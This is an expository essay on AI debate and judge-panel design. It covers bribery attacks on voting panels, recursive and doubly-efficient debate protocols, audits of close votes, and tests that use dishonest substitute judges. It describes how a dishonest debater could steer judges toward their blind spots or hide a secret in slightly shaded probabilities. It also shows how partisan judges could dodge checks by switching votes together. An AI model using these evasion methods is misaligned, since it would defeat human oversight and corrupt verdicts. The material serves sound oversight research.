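A briber can do better still with a conditional promise. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes Andrew Miller's scheme against SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which people vote on a fact and everyone in the majority receives a reward P. Suppose P is 10, Bob is right, and a briber wants Alice to win. The briber promises 11 to everyone who votes for Alice, but only if Alice loses.

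| | Bob wins | Alice wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for voting for Bob | 10 | 0 |
| Reward for voting for Alice | 11 | 10 |

Voting for Alice pays more in both columns, so a judge who cares only about money votes for her whatever the others do. If all the judges reason this way, Alice wins and the briber owes nothing. The judges only have to believe that the briber would have paid, and a contract or an escrow agent can guarantee the payment.

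The table omits the case where the other votes split evenly. The judge then decides who wins and earns 10 either way, so even a slight preference for the truth is enough to make the judge vote for Bob. The attack therefore depends on judges who think such a tie is unlikely or don't care who is right. A failed attack can also be expensive. On a panel of seven, a briber who wins only three votes owes 33.

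The attack exploits a reward for agreement, but *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a briber can capture a committee that has no such reward. For example, suppose three neighbours own a green area, and a developer wants to buy it for very little. Each neighbour would lose 100 from the sale, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus 100 if that vote is pivotal.

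| Yes votes from the other two | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −100 | −99.99 |

Voting yes is a penny better in every row, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then pivotal, and the developer gets the land for three pennies. Talking beforehand doesn't help the neighbours unless they can make a binding agreement. The trick works on committees of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. If approval must be unanimous, every yes vote is pivotal and the developer has to pay all three in full.

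The trick would also fail against a single owner, who would demand full compensation. If one company's copies of a model hold a majority on a panel, the company's choice is always decisive, so a briber can't buy it for a trivial sum, although the briber has to persuade only one party.

It is less clear how anyone would bribe an AI judge. A model in training responds to the designer's reward, which an outsider can't add to without access to the training system. The outsider could instead pay the people who run the judge, or a debater could promise the judge something in its argument. No one has published a test of either conditional bribe on AI judges.

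### Secret ballots, random draws, deposits and appeals

Secret ballots stop a briber from checking how each person voted, so the briber can't pay for pivotal votes and can pay only according to the verdict. Dal Bó calculates that this raises the cost of bribing the three neighbours from almost nothing to about 200, because the developer has to compensate two of them in full.

Secret voting makes it harder to hold people accountable for their votes. Legislators may lose their seats for a bad vote, and if that threat is strong enough, open voting protects the decision as well as secrecy does and also lets voters remove corrupt legislators. A debate designer can get the benefits of both secrecy and accountability by seeing every judge's vote and hiding the votes from everyone else. If a judge with no other interest expects a penalty of 1 for lying and has a 0.082 chance of casting the deciding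 vote, a payment that depends on the verdict would have to exceed 12 before the judge accepted it.

Hiding the votes does little if the judges run on a publicly available model. Anyone can give a copy of the model the same debate and see how it votes, at least if the designer's instructions are also known.

Random selection keeps the briber from knowing whom to pay. A briber who knows the panel of seven needs to bribe only four judges. If the designer instead draws the seven from a pool of 100 after the debate, bribing 20 of the 100 gives the briber a majority only 2.8% of the time. Random selection works against private deals, but not against a public promise to pay whoever is selected, and a conditional bribe can take that form. The pool also needs to contain different judges, because if it holds 100 copies of one model, every draw selects the same judge.

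Deposits make conditional bribes harder to fund. If each judge deposits 90 and loses it by voting with the minority, a briber in Buterin's example has to promise 101 instead of 11. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a version that takes more from the minority when the vote is closer. A briber who succeeds still pays nothing, but must first convince the judges that the larger sum is available. Deposits also punish honest judges who are outvoted, which strengthens the incentive to guess how the majority will vote. An AI judge has nothing to deposit. The company that supplies it could put up money or risk losing the contract. That would give the company a reason to supply a good judge, but wouldn't change the judge's own goals.

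UMA, a blockchain system for settling disputed facts, combines deposits with rewards for agreement. Its token holders vote in proportion to their holdings, and those in the minority lose a little of their deposits. In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a bet worth about $7 million on the prediction market Polymarket over whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They ruled that Ukraine had agreed, although the two governments had signed nothing. According to press reports, one holder cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. Polymarket conceded that the ruling went against its own clarification but refused refunds.

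Nobody has shown that bribery played a part. A quarter of the vote isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way. They may have believed the ruling was right, but the rules also gave them a reason to side with a large holder they expected to win.

Appeals let a later panel overturn a captured panel's ruling. Kleros, another blockchain dispute service, draws jurors at random, allows appeals to panels of about twice the size, and rewards jurors according to the final ruling. A briber then has to prepare for every possible round. Buterin considered a similar scheme, in which each round decides who deserved a reward in the previous one, and found it fragile. If a briber will actually pay everyone in some distant round, judges in the round before expect this and have a reason to cooperate with the briber. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

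Appeals cost little when the judges are AIs, and they can be useful if they go to a different model or to a person who can check the disputed step. An appeal from one copy of a model to fifteen others will usually confirm the mistake. The last round should therefore go to the judge whose errors and interests have least in common with the first panel's, even if that judge is too slow or expensive to hear every debate.

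## Deciding which questions in a long debate reach the judges

A trusted judge who is too slow or expensive to hear every debate in full could still settle one small point in each. In recursive debate, the debaters break a question into smaller ones, pick one they disagree about, and repeat until the remaining question is small enough for a judge to check.

### Narrowing a sum to one addition

Demski's long list of numbers is the simplest case. Suppose the list is 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6 and 4. The total is 38, but Alice claims it is 40.

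1. Alice has to give a sum for each half of the list. She says 17 for the first half, which is correct, and 23 for the second.
2. Bob accepts the 17 and disputes the 23, because the last four numbers add up to 21.
3. Alice splits those four into pairs and says that 9 + 2 = 11 and 6 + 4 = 12.
4. Bob disputes the 12. The judge adds 6 and 4, gets 10, and rules for Bob.

Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but her figures have to add up to 40, so at every level at least one of them is wrong. The judge does one addition instead of seven. With 1,024 numbers, the debaters would split the list nine times and the judge would still do one addition instead of 1,023.

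The drawback is that a single report from the judge now replaces seven checks, or 1,023. If the judge reports that 6 + 4 is 12, Alice wins the debate about all eight numbers, much as one false vote on a premise can overturn a conclusion.

A designer can use some of the saved effort to have more judges decide the disputed claim. Suppose seven judges are available, each right 80% of the time. If each checks one of the seven additions and a total must pass every check, a correct total passes only 21% of the time. If all seven judge the disputed addition and the majority decides, the verdict is right 96.7% of the time, and a single vote rarely decides it. So recursive debate doesn't force a designer to rely on one judge, though doing so is tempting because it takes little effort.

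### How few bits a judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) a judge must read to always reach the right verdict.

They treat a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the whole calculation or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, then its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most:

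log₂ s + 3 bits

A circuit with 1,048,576 gates therefore needs 23 bits, 20 for the location of the gate and three for its contents. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

Their main theorem is more general. If debate can settle a problem with transcripts of manageable length and an efficient judge, the judge can settle it by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. There is little room to improve on this, because when the answer depends on all n bits of a question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits.

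Even if a judge has to check only a few bits of a million-step project, this can take much longer than a few seconds. One bit might record whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous, and a lawyer might need a day to decide that. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the bad gate, and that the judge never misreads anything. Because the judge reads only three bits of content, a single misreading can reverse the verdict.

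### Doubly-efficient debate, step by step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, presents a protocol that allows for real debaters' limited computing power and real judges' disagreements with one another. The honest debater needs only somewhat more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task.

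One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a written plan with many steps, some of which need human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Since people will disagree about that, the protocol uses the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes.

1. At each step, Alice states this probability. For one doubtful study, Alice says 0.75.
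2. Alice and Bob each draw a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so draws of 0.62 and 0.85 give 0.47. As long as one of them draws fairly, the other can't bias the result.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the step counts as a yes. Here 0.47 is below 0.75, so Alice treats the study as flawed and moves on.
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step by objecting to Alice's probability. Judges then answer that one question. If the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.
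5. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

Bob loses if he objects when there is no error, so he has an incentive to object only to real errors. The judges only have to decide whether the study is flawed, not who won the debate.

The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. A designer can raise this rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. With 101 independent repetitions, the honest side would win about 98% of the time.

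### The K-Lipschitz condition

Alice's probabilities will always be slightly off, and over thousands of steps the small errors could add up to a wrong answer. The theorem therefore covers only procedures that are fairly insensitive to them. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the judgments changes the probability of a final yes by at most:

K × the largest change in the probability of any single judgment

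Suppose a procedure uses 100 judgments. If it follows one chosen at random, raising each judgment's probability of yes by one percentage point raises the chance of a final yes by one point, so K is 1. If the final answer is yes only when all 100 judgments are yes, lowering each probability from 100% to 99% lowers the chance of a final yes from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 63. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether the number of yes answers is odd, where changing one answer always flips the result.

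A procedure with T steps never has a K much larger than T, so the condition always holds for some K. But the number of judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T. K is small for an average over many studies but large for a long proof in which every step must hold.

### Twenty million judgments

The original proof sets d to 150K, rounded up. When Bob objects, the protocol collects 192 × d² × log 100 judgments on the disputed step, and Alice wins if their average is within 1/(4d) of the probability she stated. The logarithm is natural, so log 100 is about 4.6.

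| K | d | Judgments on the disputed step | Tolerance | Misreports that move the average by the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 20 million | 0.17 percentage points | 33,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 80 million | 0.083 points | 66,000 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 2 billion | 0.017 points | 330,000 |

With K at 1, a single judge's vote has practically no chance of being pivotal. If Alice's estimate of 0.75 is exactly right, random variation moves the average of 20 million honest judgments by about 0.01 percentage points, which is 17 times smaller than the tolerance. About 33,000 judges would have to misreport in the same direction to change the result. The proof allows an honest Alice's estimate to be off by up to half the tolerance, in which case about 17,000 could be enough.

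However, 33,000 is only one in 600 judges. Such a large number is reassuring if judges must be bribed one at a time, but much less so if something affects all of them slightly, such as a change in the wording of their instructions.

These constants make the proof work and are not a recommended panel size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. With 100 judges, random variation can move the average by about ten percentage points, so the tolerance would have to be at least that wide, and ten misreports could also move the average that far. Errors of ten points at every step might be acceptable when K is 1, but when K is 10 the bound allows them to change the final answer completely.

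The calculation also fails if the judges aren't independent, for example if they confer or read the same news story just before voting. A correlation of only 0.001 between their answers would make 20 million judges equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. The average would then typically vary by 1.4 points, eight times the tolerance, so an honest Alice would often lose and some false claims would pass.

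Errors that all judges share cause a different problem. Twenty million runs of one AI model can be independent draws of that model's opinion, so they satisfy the theorem's conditions. But the theorem then guarantees only that the verdict matches that opinion. If the model is wrong about which studies are flawed, the protocol treats its mistake as the truth, and training rewards Alice for predicting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how to handle judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem.

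### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out an argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish. Many questions have no argument short enough for that, and recursive debate on them runs into the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Even if Bob, the honest debater, knows that the claim is wrong, he has only a 1% chance of disputing the false sub-claim. If the same thing happens at three levels in a row, his chance falls to one in a million, so he almost always loses.

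Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), removes the need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses which sub-claim to pursue, and gains by choosing one where Bob's probability is wrong. In the example, Bob can honestly say 99% for each of the 100 sub-claims, and Alice can't exploit that because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

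This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't drastically change whether the main claim is true. An argument that needs all 100 sub-claims isn't stable. Bob's 99% for each sub-claim is only one percentage point below what he would say if they were all true, but that difference separates a false conclusion from a true one. Like the K-Lipschitz condition, stability excludes arguments that require judgments to be more precise than they can be.

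*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the debaters argue about how stable an argument is. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a lie by picking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single bad paper would make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's rules, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this fragile. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim and the debate continues on it.

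The number ρ measures fragility. If the main claim is false and Bob samples sub-claims with the right probabilities, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. In the 66-paper case, ρ is about 4. After d levels, the chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, this bound is 1 in 1,024, so Bob needs about 4,700 runs to catch a lie with 99% probability. Checking every branch would mean looking at 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims.

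Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to judges is through questions and answers. The 23-bit figure is consistent with this because Bob had unlimited computing power in that case and could go straight to the error.

The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate because it makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways, and the result holds only on average over many questions.

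All of this assumes that the judges answer correctly, and the new protocol could be very sensitive to judges who don't. With perfect judges, one caught lie in 4,700 runs is enough to prove Alice wrong. But if judges reject a true claim once in every 1,000 judgments, and one rejection still loses the debate, an honest Alice loses 99% of the time. A judge who wants Bob to win needs to receive only one of the 4,700 questions. A designer would have to require several rejections, or send each rejected claim to a second panel, and then recalculate the guarantee.

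### A test with reinforcement learning

Training can fail to find a strategy that is best in theory. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. They began with a one-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final sub-claims, checking each one several times and taking a majority vote.

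The estimator trained at every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' answers, and the prover trained at every fifth round to earn more reward. Neither learnt much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

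Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The evidence for this is thin. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show that the incentives led it to behave badly. The debates were also shallow, because deeper ones would have taken too much computation. Training the largest model for 120 rounds already took four days. The experiment also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. In the Google DeepMind experiments, which used stronger models in a simpler game, the debaters did respond to their rewards.

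The more useful finding is that the judges' verdicts on the final sub-claims were noisy and only weakly related to whether the answer was correct. Confused sub-claims made the judges less reliable, which gave the estimator worse examples to learn from and the prover a worse signal. Guan and Hou suggest first making sure the judges' answers are stable, then training the estimator alone, and only then letting it and the prover play each other.

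### Errors that debaters can steer towards

Noise averages out over enough judgments, but systematic mistakes by judges don't. Carro and colleagues summarise Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, as arguing that such mistakes can let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury, especially a diverse one, might reduce the risk.

Recursive debate makes such mistakes more dangerous because the debaters influence which question the judge receives. Suppose a debate could end at any of 1,023 small claims, and the judge is always wrong about 1% of them, or about ten. A dishonest Alice can arrange her argument so that its only false claim is one the judge will accept. Bob can find the lie, dispute it, and still lose. A dishonest Bob has an even easier task, since he only needs to dispute a true claim that the judge will reject. A judge who is right about 99%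 of randomly chosen claims could therefore be wrong in nearly every debate where a dishonest debater knows which claims the judge gets wrong. This is the worst case, because a claim the judge wrongly accepts helps Alice only if she can use it to support her false conclusion.

A jury helps if its members have different weaknesses. If seven judges are each wrong about 1% of claims, independently of one another, a majority is wrong about fewer than one claim in a million, and only about one debate in 3,000 contains such a claim. But if all seven also share a blind spot covering 0.1% of claims, 64% of debates contain a claim that misleads the whole jury. A shared blind spot that small would hardly show up on randomly chosen questions.

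That is a demanding task for a jury, and Carro and colleagues found no significant gain for AI panels in their own tests of the remedy. Drawing the jurors only after the debaters have settled on a disputed claim should help, because the debaters then can't tailor the claim to particular jurors.

People seem to share some blind spots too. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. After researching the answers online, participants became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. In an earlier experiment with a weaker model, people who could question the model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. With short arguments for both sides, people reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. These experiments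 show how checking can strengthen a mistake instead of correcting it, though they weren't recursive debates.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, suggests changing the rules instead of the judges. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction ε of the possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on that fraction of questions. A lie that depends on the judge getting one question wrong no longer works, because Bob can overwrite that answer. Some true claims also lose, because the only argument for them is a chain in which every step matters. Irving is less sure what happens when debaters have limited computing power, since Bob could then overwrite only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

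Small questions also offer some protection against judges who lie on purpose. A judge who wants Alice to win has to know which answer would help her. If the designer shows the judge only one study and asks whether its method is flawed, without revealing the original question or who said what, the judge has little basis for working that out. The designer can also reword the claim so that "yes" sometimes helps Alice and sometimes Bob. This protection is inferred from the structure of the protocol and still needs testing. It will also be weaker for the many disputed claims whose content reveals which side they favour.

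### Influence that leaves the verdict correct

Debaters write most of what judges read, and they can use it for purposes other than winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win honestly, because it can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater with another aim can pick whichever winning argument serves that aim best. In the caffeine review, Alice could reach the right conclusion while drawing mostly on studies that make one brand of energy drink look good.

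Holland and colleagues analyse this in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice must state probabilities close to the true ones but the protocol tolerates small errors. Alice can use these errors to pass on a secret with two possible values. She states every probability slightly too high to signal one value, or slightly too low to signal the other. Each statement is still accurate enough to survive a challenge, and her chance of winning hardly changes.

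The information in each statement grows with the square of the shading, and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps until the whole secret is revealed. If Alice halves the shading, each step carries a quarter of the information, but she can make up for it with four times as many steps. This strategy suits long debates, which recursive protocols are designed to make practical.

The secret could be a message to a judge. A partisan judge who sees only an anonymous claim doesn't know which answer would help Alice, but a pattern in Alice's figures or wording could reveal it. Holland and colleagues don't discuss that case, though their model suggests that hiding the debaters' names may not be enough. A debater might also use one debate to influence how the same judge thinks about the next. Every verdict could still be correct, so a designer who measured only accuracy wouldn't notice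 the influence.

Their remedy is to let Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single statement. Bob compares Alice's probabilities with the expected ones over a stretch of consecutive steps, where small errors in the same direction add up and become detectable. This makes it harder for Alice to keep shading her probabilities, but it gives the judge more work. Alice can still choose which true things to mention. A designer can limit that by showing judges only the disputed step and the facts needed to check it, and by using different judges for related debates.

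## Checking close votes and testing the protocol

A designer can sometimes check a verdict without relying on the judges' opinions, for example by running a program or looking up a source. If checking every verdict is impractical, the obvious ones to check are those decided by a single vote.

### Replacing one vote with a test

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) tried this with a panel that judged computer programs. Seven AI models each wrote solutions to 463 short programming problems, for a total of 3,241 solutions. Seven other models, each from a different company, read every solution without running it and voted on whether it was correct. There was no debate. A full set of tests for each problem determined whether the solutions were actually correct. As the check, Shu ran only the first fifth of those tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result.

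Replacing one vote can turn a 4–3 vote into 3–4, but it can only turn a 5–2 vote into 4–3, which leaves the verdict unchanged. On an odd panel with equally weighted votes, the check can therefore change only verdicts with a margin of one, however accurate it is. Shu's panel split 4–3 on 525 solutions (16.2%).

Checking the close votes corrected mistakes on this panel, though arithmetic alone doesn't show that it would. The panel was wrong on 38% of the close votes and 14% of the others, while the partial test was right on 82% of the close votes.

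| Policy | Solutions checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0% | 82.44% |
| Check solutions at random | 16.2% | 82.74% |
| Check close votes, replace a random judge | 16.2% | 84.26% |
| Check close votes, replace a judge in the majority | 16.2% | 85.62% |
| Best single judge | 0% | 87.16% |
| Partial test alone | 100% | 87.60% |

The replacement rule matters because three of the seven judges in a close vote already disagree with the majority. If the test also disagrees, replacing a random judge overturns the verdict only four times in seven, while replacing a judge from the majority always does. Replacing a majority judge therefore in effect lets the test decide all close votes.

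In the table, the partial test alone and the best judge each did better than any version of the panel. Shu recommends checking close votes only to designers who must keep a panel, perhaps because a rule requires verdicts from several companies. The panel made 370 of its 569 errors outside the close votes, so even a perfect check on every close vote would have raised accuracy to only 88.6%.

The check also suited this panel unusually well. A partial test can miss a bug, but it can't fail a program that passes the full set of tests. The panel tended to err the other way, rejecting 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close and 7.5% otherwise. A person who checks debates may well share the judges' mistakes. Shu also compared the replacement rules on the same data that had suggested the idea, so the 85.62% still has to be confirmed on new problems. The basic pattern did recur with nine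 judges and on a harder set of problems.

Checking fewer programs saved little time here, since a partial test took 49 milliseconds and a judge's vote took 5.72 seconds. In a debate, where a check might take a lawyer a day, fewer checks would save a lot of time.

The effective number of votes fell only from 2.61 to 2.57 when the test replaced a judge, a change that chance could explain. A designer who looked only at that figure would have discarded a useful check.

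### Panels with an even number of judges

Shu also formed all seven possible six-judge panels from the same votes and counted a tie as a rejection, so a panel needed four votes to accept. If one judge switches sides, a 3–3 tie can become an acceptance, and a 4–2 acceptance can become a tie and so a rejection. A 4–2 rejection has the same margin as a 4–2 acceptance, but one switch can at most make it a tie, so the panel still rejects.

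Replacing a random judge raised accuracy by 30.1 percentage points on ties and 0.8 points on 4–2 votes to accept, but did not change accuracy on 4–2 votes to reject. The gain on ties was probably so large because the tie rule rejected every tied program, although 80.4% of the programs in the study were correct. On a panel with an even number of judges, the designer should choose what to check by the number of votes to accept rather than by the margin alone.

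### Weak checks and unanimous mistakes

Shu credits the idea of checking close votes to earlier work. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, had five AI judges decide whether 960 short logical arguments were valid, and used a logic program to settle the 76 that split 3–2. By itself, the logic program was right only 74.7% of the time, because the language model that translated the arguments into logic made errors. Using it on the close votes still raised the panel's accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%.

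The logic program was right 19 of the 30 times it overruled the panel, a lead that could be due to chance. When it also decided 4–1 votes, accuracy fell to 91.7%. A check that is less accurate than the panel overall may therefore help on close votes, but it lowers accuracy when the panel mostly agrees.

Close votes can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes. *JuryProbe* measured how much this matters with a panel of three small models, where every disagreement is a close vote. The models judged short factual claims, half of which the researchers had made false by changing a number.

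| When the judges get a trusted source | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| When they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| When the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |

The 20.1% in the middle row are false claims that all three judges accepted. Checking every acceptance caught them with a few more calls, but true claims that had been rejected stayed rejected because nobody rechecked rejections. The check was easy because these sources directly contradicted the altered numbers. On scientific claims, with a crude search for sources, checking acceptances still cut false acceptances from 21.1% to 1.6%, but it also halved the share of true claims accepted. A designer who mainly fears passing bad answers should probably prioritize checking acceptances over checking close votes.

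### What a dishonest judge could do about the checks

None of these judges had a stake in the verdict. We infer from the vote counts how a partisan judge would respond to checks, but nobody has tested this on AI judges. Suppose seven judges vote in secret and an independent check decides every close vote. Erin, one of the judges, wants Alice to win, although Bob seems right.

If the other six judges split evenly, Erin's lie turns a 4–3 vote for Bob into a 4–3 vote for Alice. The designer checks the verdict either way, so the lie achieves nothing. A single judge can only flip a vote this close, so the designer checks any verdict that one judge flips.

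Erin can still influence whether a check happens. If the others favour Alice 4–2, Erin's honest vote for Bob makes the count 4–3 and triggers a check, while a dishonest vote for Alice makes it 5–2 and prevents one. If the others favour Bob 4–2, an honest vote gives him a 5–2 win without a check, while a dishonest vote makes the count 4–3 and triggers a check that Alice may wrongly win.

These opportunities are worth less to Erin than an unchecked vote. When Bob is right and the others are each right 80% of the time, lying changes the outcome in 8.2% of debates without checks. This falls to 1.5% with perfect checks on close votes, and to 3.8% with checks that are right 90% of the time, independently of the judges.

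A judge can also waste the designer's money. Seven honest judges of this quality produce a close vote in 14% of debates. If one of them always votes against its own belief, the share rises to 28%, and the designer pays for twice as many checks.

Two judges can avoid triggering a check. If an honest vote would be 4–3 for Bob and two of Bob's voters switch, Alice wins 5–2 and the designer doesn't check. The designer could instead check verdicts with margins of up to three, which covers every verdict that two judges can flip, or up to five, which covers every verdict that three can flip. On Shu's panel, this would mean checking 39% or 71% of the verdicts instead of 16%.

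Elections pose a similar problem. In *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots*, Elkind, Gan and colleagues (2019) modelled an attacker who alters the vote counts in some districts and a defender who can recount only a limited number. The attacker has to alter more districts than the defender can recount, since otherwise the defender restores all the correct counts. But the defender in this model can see which districts the attacker altered, whereas the designer of a debate sees only the votes.

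### Random audits

A random audit checks a verdict chosen at random, regardless of the vote count. The table below gives the chance that the designer checks a verdict in different situations. The judges are the same as in the previous example, and random audits have the same budget as checks on close votes. In the last column, the designer checks every close vote and 5% of the other verdicts.

| Situation (Alice's votes first) | Close votes only | Random audits only | Both |
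|---|---|---|---|
| Seven honest judges vote | 14% | 14% | 19% |
| One judge turns 3–4 into 4–3 | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| One judge turns 4–3 into 5–2 | 0% | 14% | 5% |
| Two judges turn 3–4 into 5–2 | 0% | 14% | 5% |
| All seven accept the same false claim | 0% | 14% | 5% |

The mixture looks like the best default. A 5% audit rate would probably miss any one corrupted verdict, but training involves many debates. Two judges who corrupt 100 verdicts this way have only a 0.6% chance of escaping every audit.

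Honest judges also make mistakes, so it makes more sense to look for judges whose mistakes favour one side across many audits than to punish a single wrong vote.

Audits can also give judges a reason to be honest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies students who grade one another's work and may not bother to read it. The teacher also grades a random sample, rewards students whose grades agree with the teacher's on that sample, and gives a fixed reward for the rest. If the teacher samples enough, honest grading is every student's best choice whatever the others do. The peer-prediction methods the paper examines needed more of the teacher's grades to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. Such comparisons depend on the measure, though, and *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes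 a common scale for the two approaches.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) works out the fewest audits that make honesty the best choice for graders when the audit rate can depend on the grade they report. In one example, 80% of assignments are good, three students grade each assignment, and each student is right 90% of the time. With a fixed audit rate, the teacher has to grade half of the assignments. Auditing 10% of "good" grades and 29% of the rarer "bad" ones reduces this to 18%.

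Their proof shows that the best audit rate depends on a student's own grade and not on what the other students report. It assumes that students only want to save effort and don't care which grade an assignment gets. A partisan judge's gain does depend on the other votes, so the result doesn't directly count against checking close votes, even though whether a vote is close depends entirely on the other judges.

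For a partisan, the reward for agreeing with an audit also has to outweigh their stake in the verdict. In the earlier example, a lie was worth 0.82 to Erin and lowered her chance of being right by 60 percentage points. If 5% of verdicts were audited and there were no other checks, the reward for agreement would have to exceed about 27.

### Replacing judges to test a protocol

Before using a protocol, a designer can measure how much power a dishonest judge would have by replacing honest judges with dishonest ones and counting the verdicts that change.

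1. Run the panel on debates about questions with known answers and record every vote. Run it again with nothing changed, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
2. Replace one judge with a substitute who always votes for Alice, and count the changed verdicts. Do this for each judge in turn, then repeat it with a substitute who always votes for Bob.
3. Replace every pair of judges, and then all the copies of each model together.
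4. Repeat the test with secret votes, with an open count and with discussion.
5. Compare what a judge could gain with the expected penalty.

The second run matters because a judge can vote differently on the same case. Shu gave close cases to the same judges five times with the models' randomness set to zero, and 3 of 15 sampled combinations of case and judge still produced at least one different vote. The order of the answers also affects judges, so the designer should keep it fixed while replacing judges.

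Suppose the panel has five members, two of them copies of one model, and the designer records these votes.

| Debate | Right side | Carla | Dev | Erin | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | Alice | Alice | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob, 3–2 |
| 2 | Bob | Bob | Alice | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob, 4–1 |
| 3 | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob, 5–0 |
| 4 | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice | Bob | Bob | Alice, 3–2 |

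Replacing Erin or either copy with a substitute who always votes for Alice changes the verdict in debate 1, while replacing Carla or Dev changes nothing. Single substitutions therefore change 3 verdicts in 20. Replacing two judges at a time changes 15 verdicts in 40, nine in debate 1 and six in debate 2. Replacing one copy changes one verdict, but anyone who can tamper with the model the copies share can replace both and change two. A substitute who always votes for Bob can change only debate 4.

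If the judges vote in secret, the designer can do all this by editing the recorded votes, without running new debates. If the judges see a count or talk to one another, the substitute has to take part, because its votes or arguments may sway the others. With an open count, a substitute that votes last should lie only when the lie would change the verdict, as a real partisan would.

To compare the result with the penalty, the designer can use the earlier condition for a profitable lie. That condition depends on changed verdicts per lie, so the designer should leave out debates in which the original judge voted for the substitute's side anyway. Suppose the substitute for Erin lies in 150 debates and changes 12 verdicts, a rate of 8%. At the earlier stakes, lying is profitable only if the rate is above 10%, so Erin seems to have no reason to lie. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about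 5% to 13%, so the designer would need more debates to be sure.

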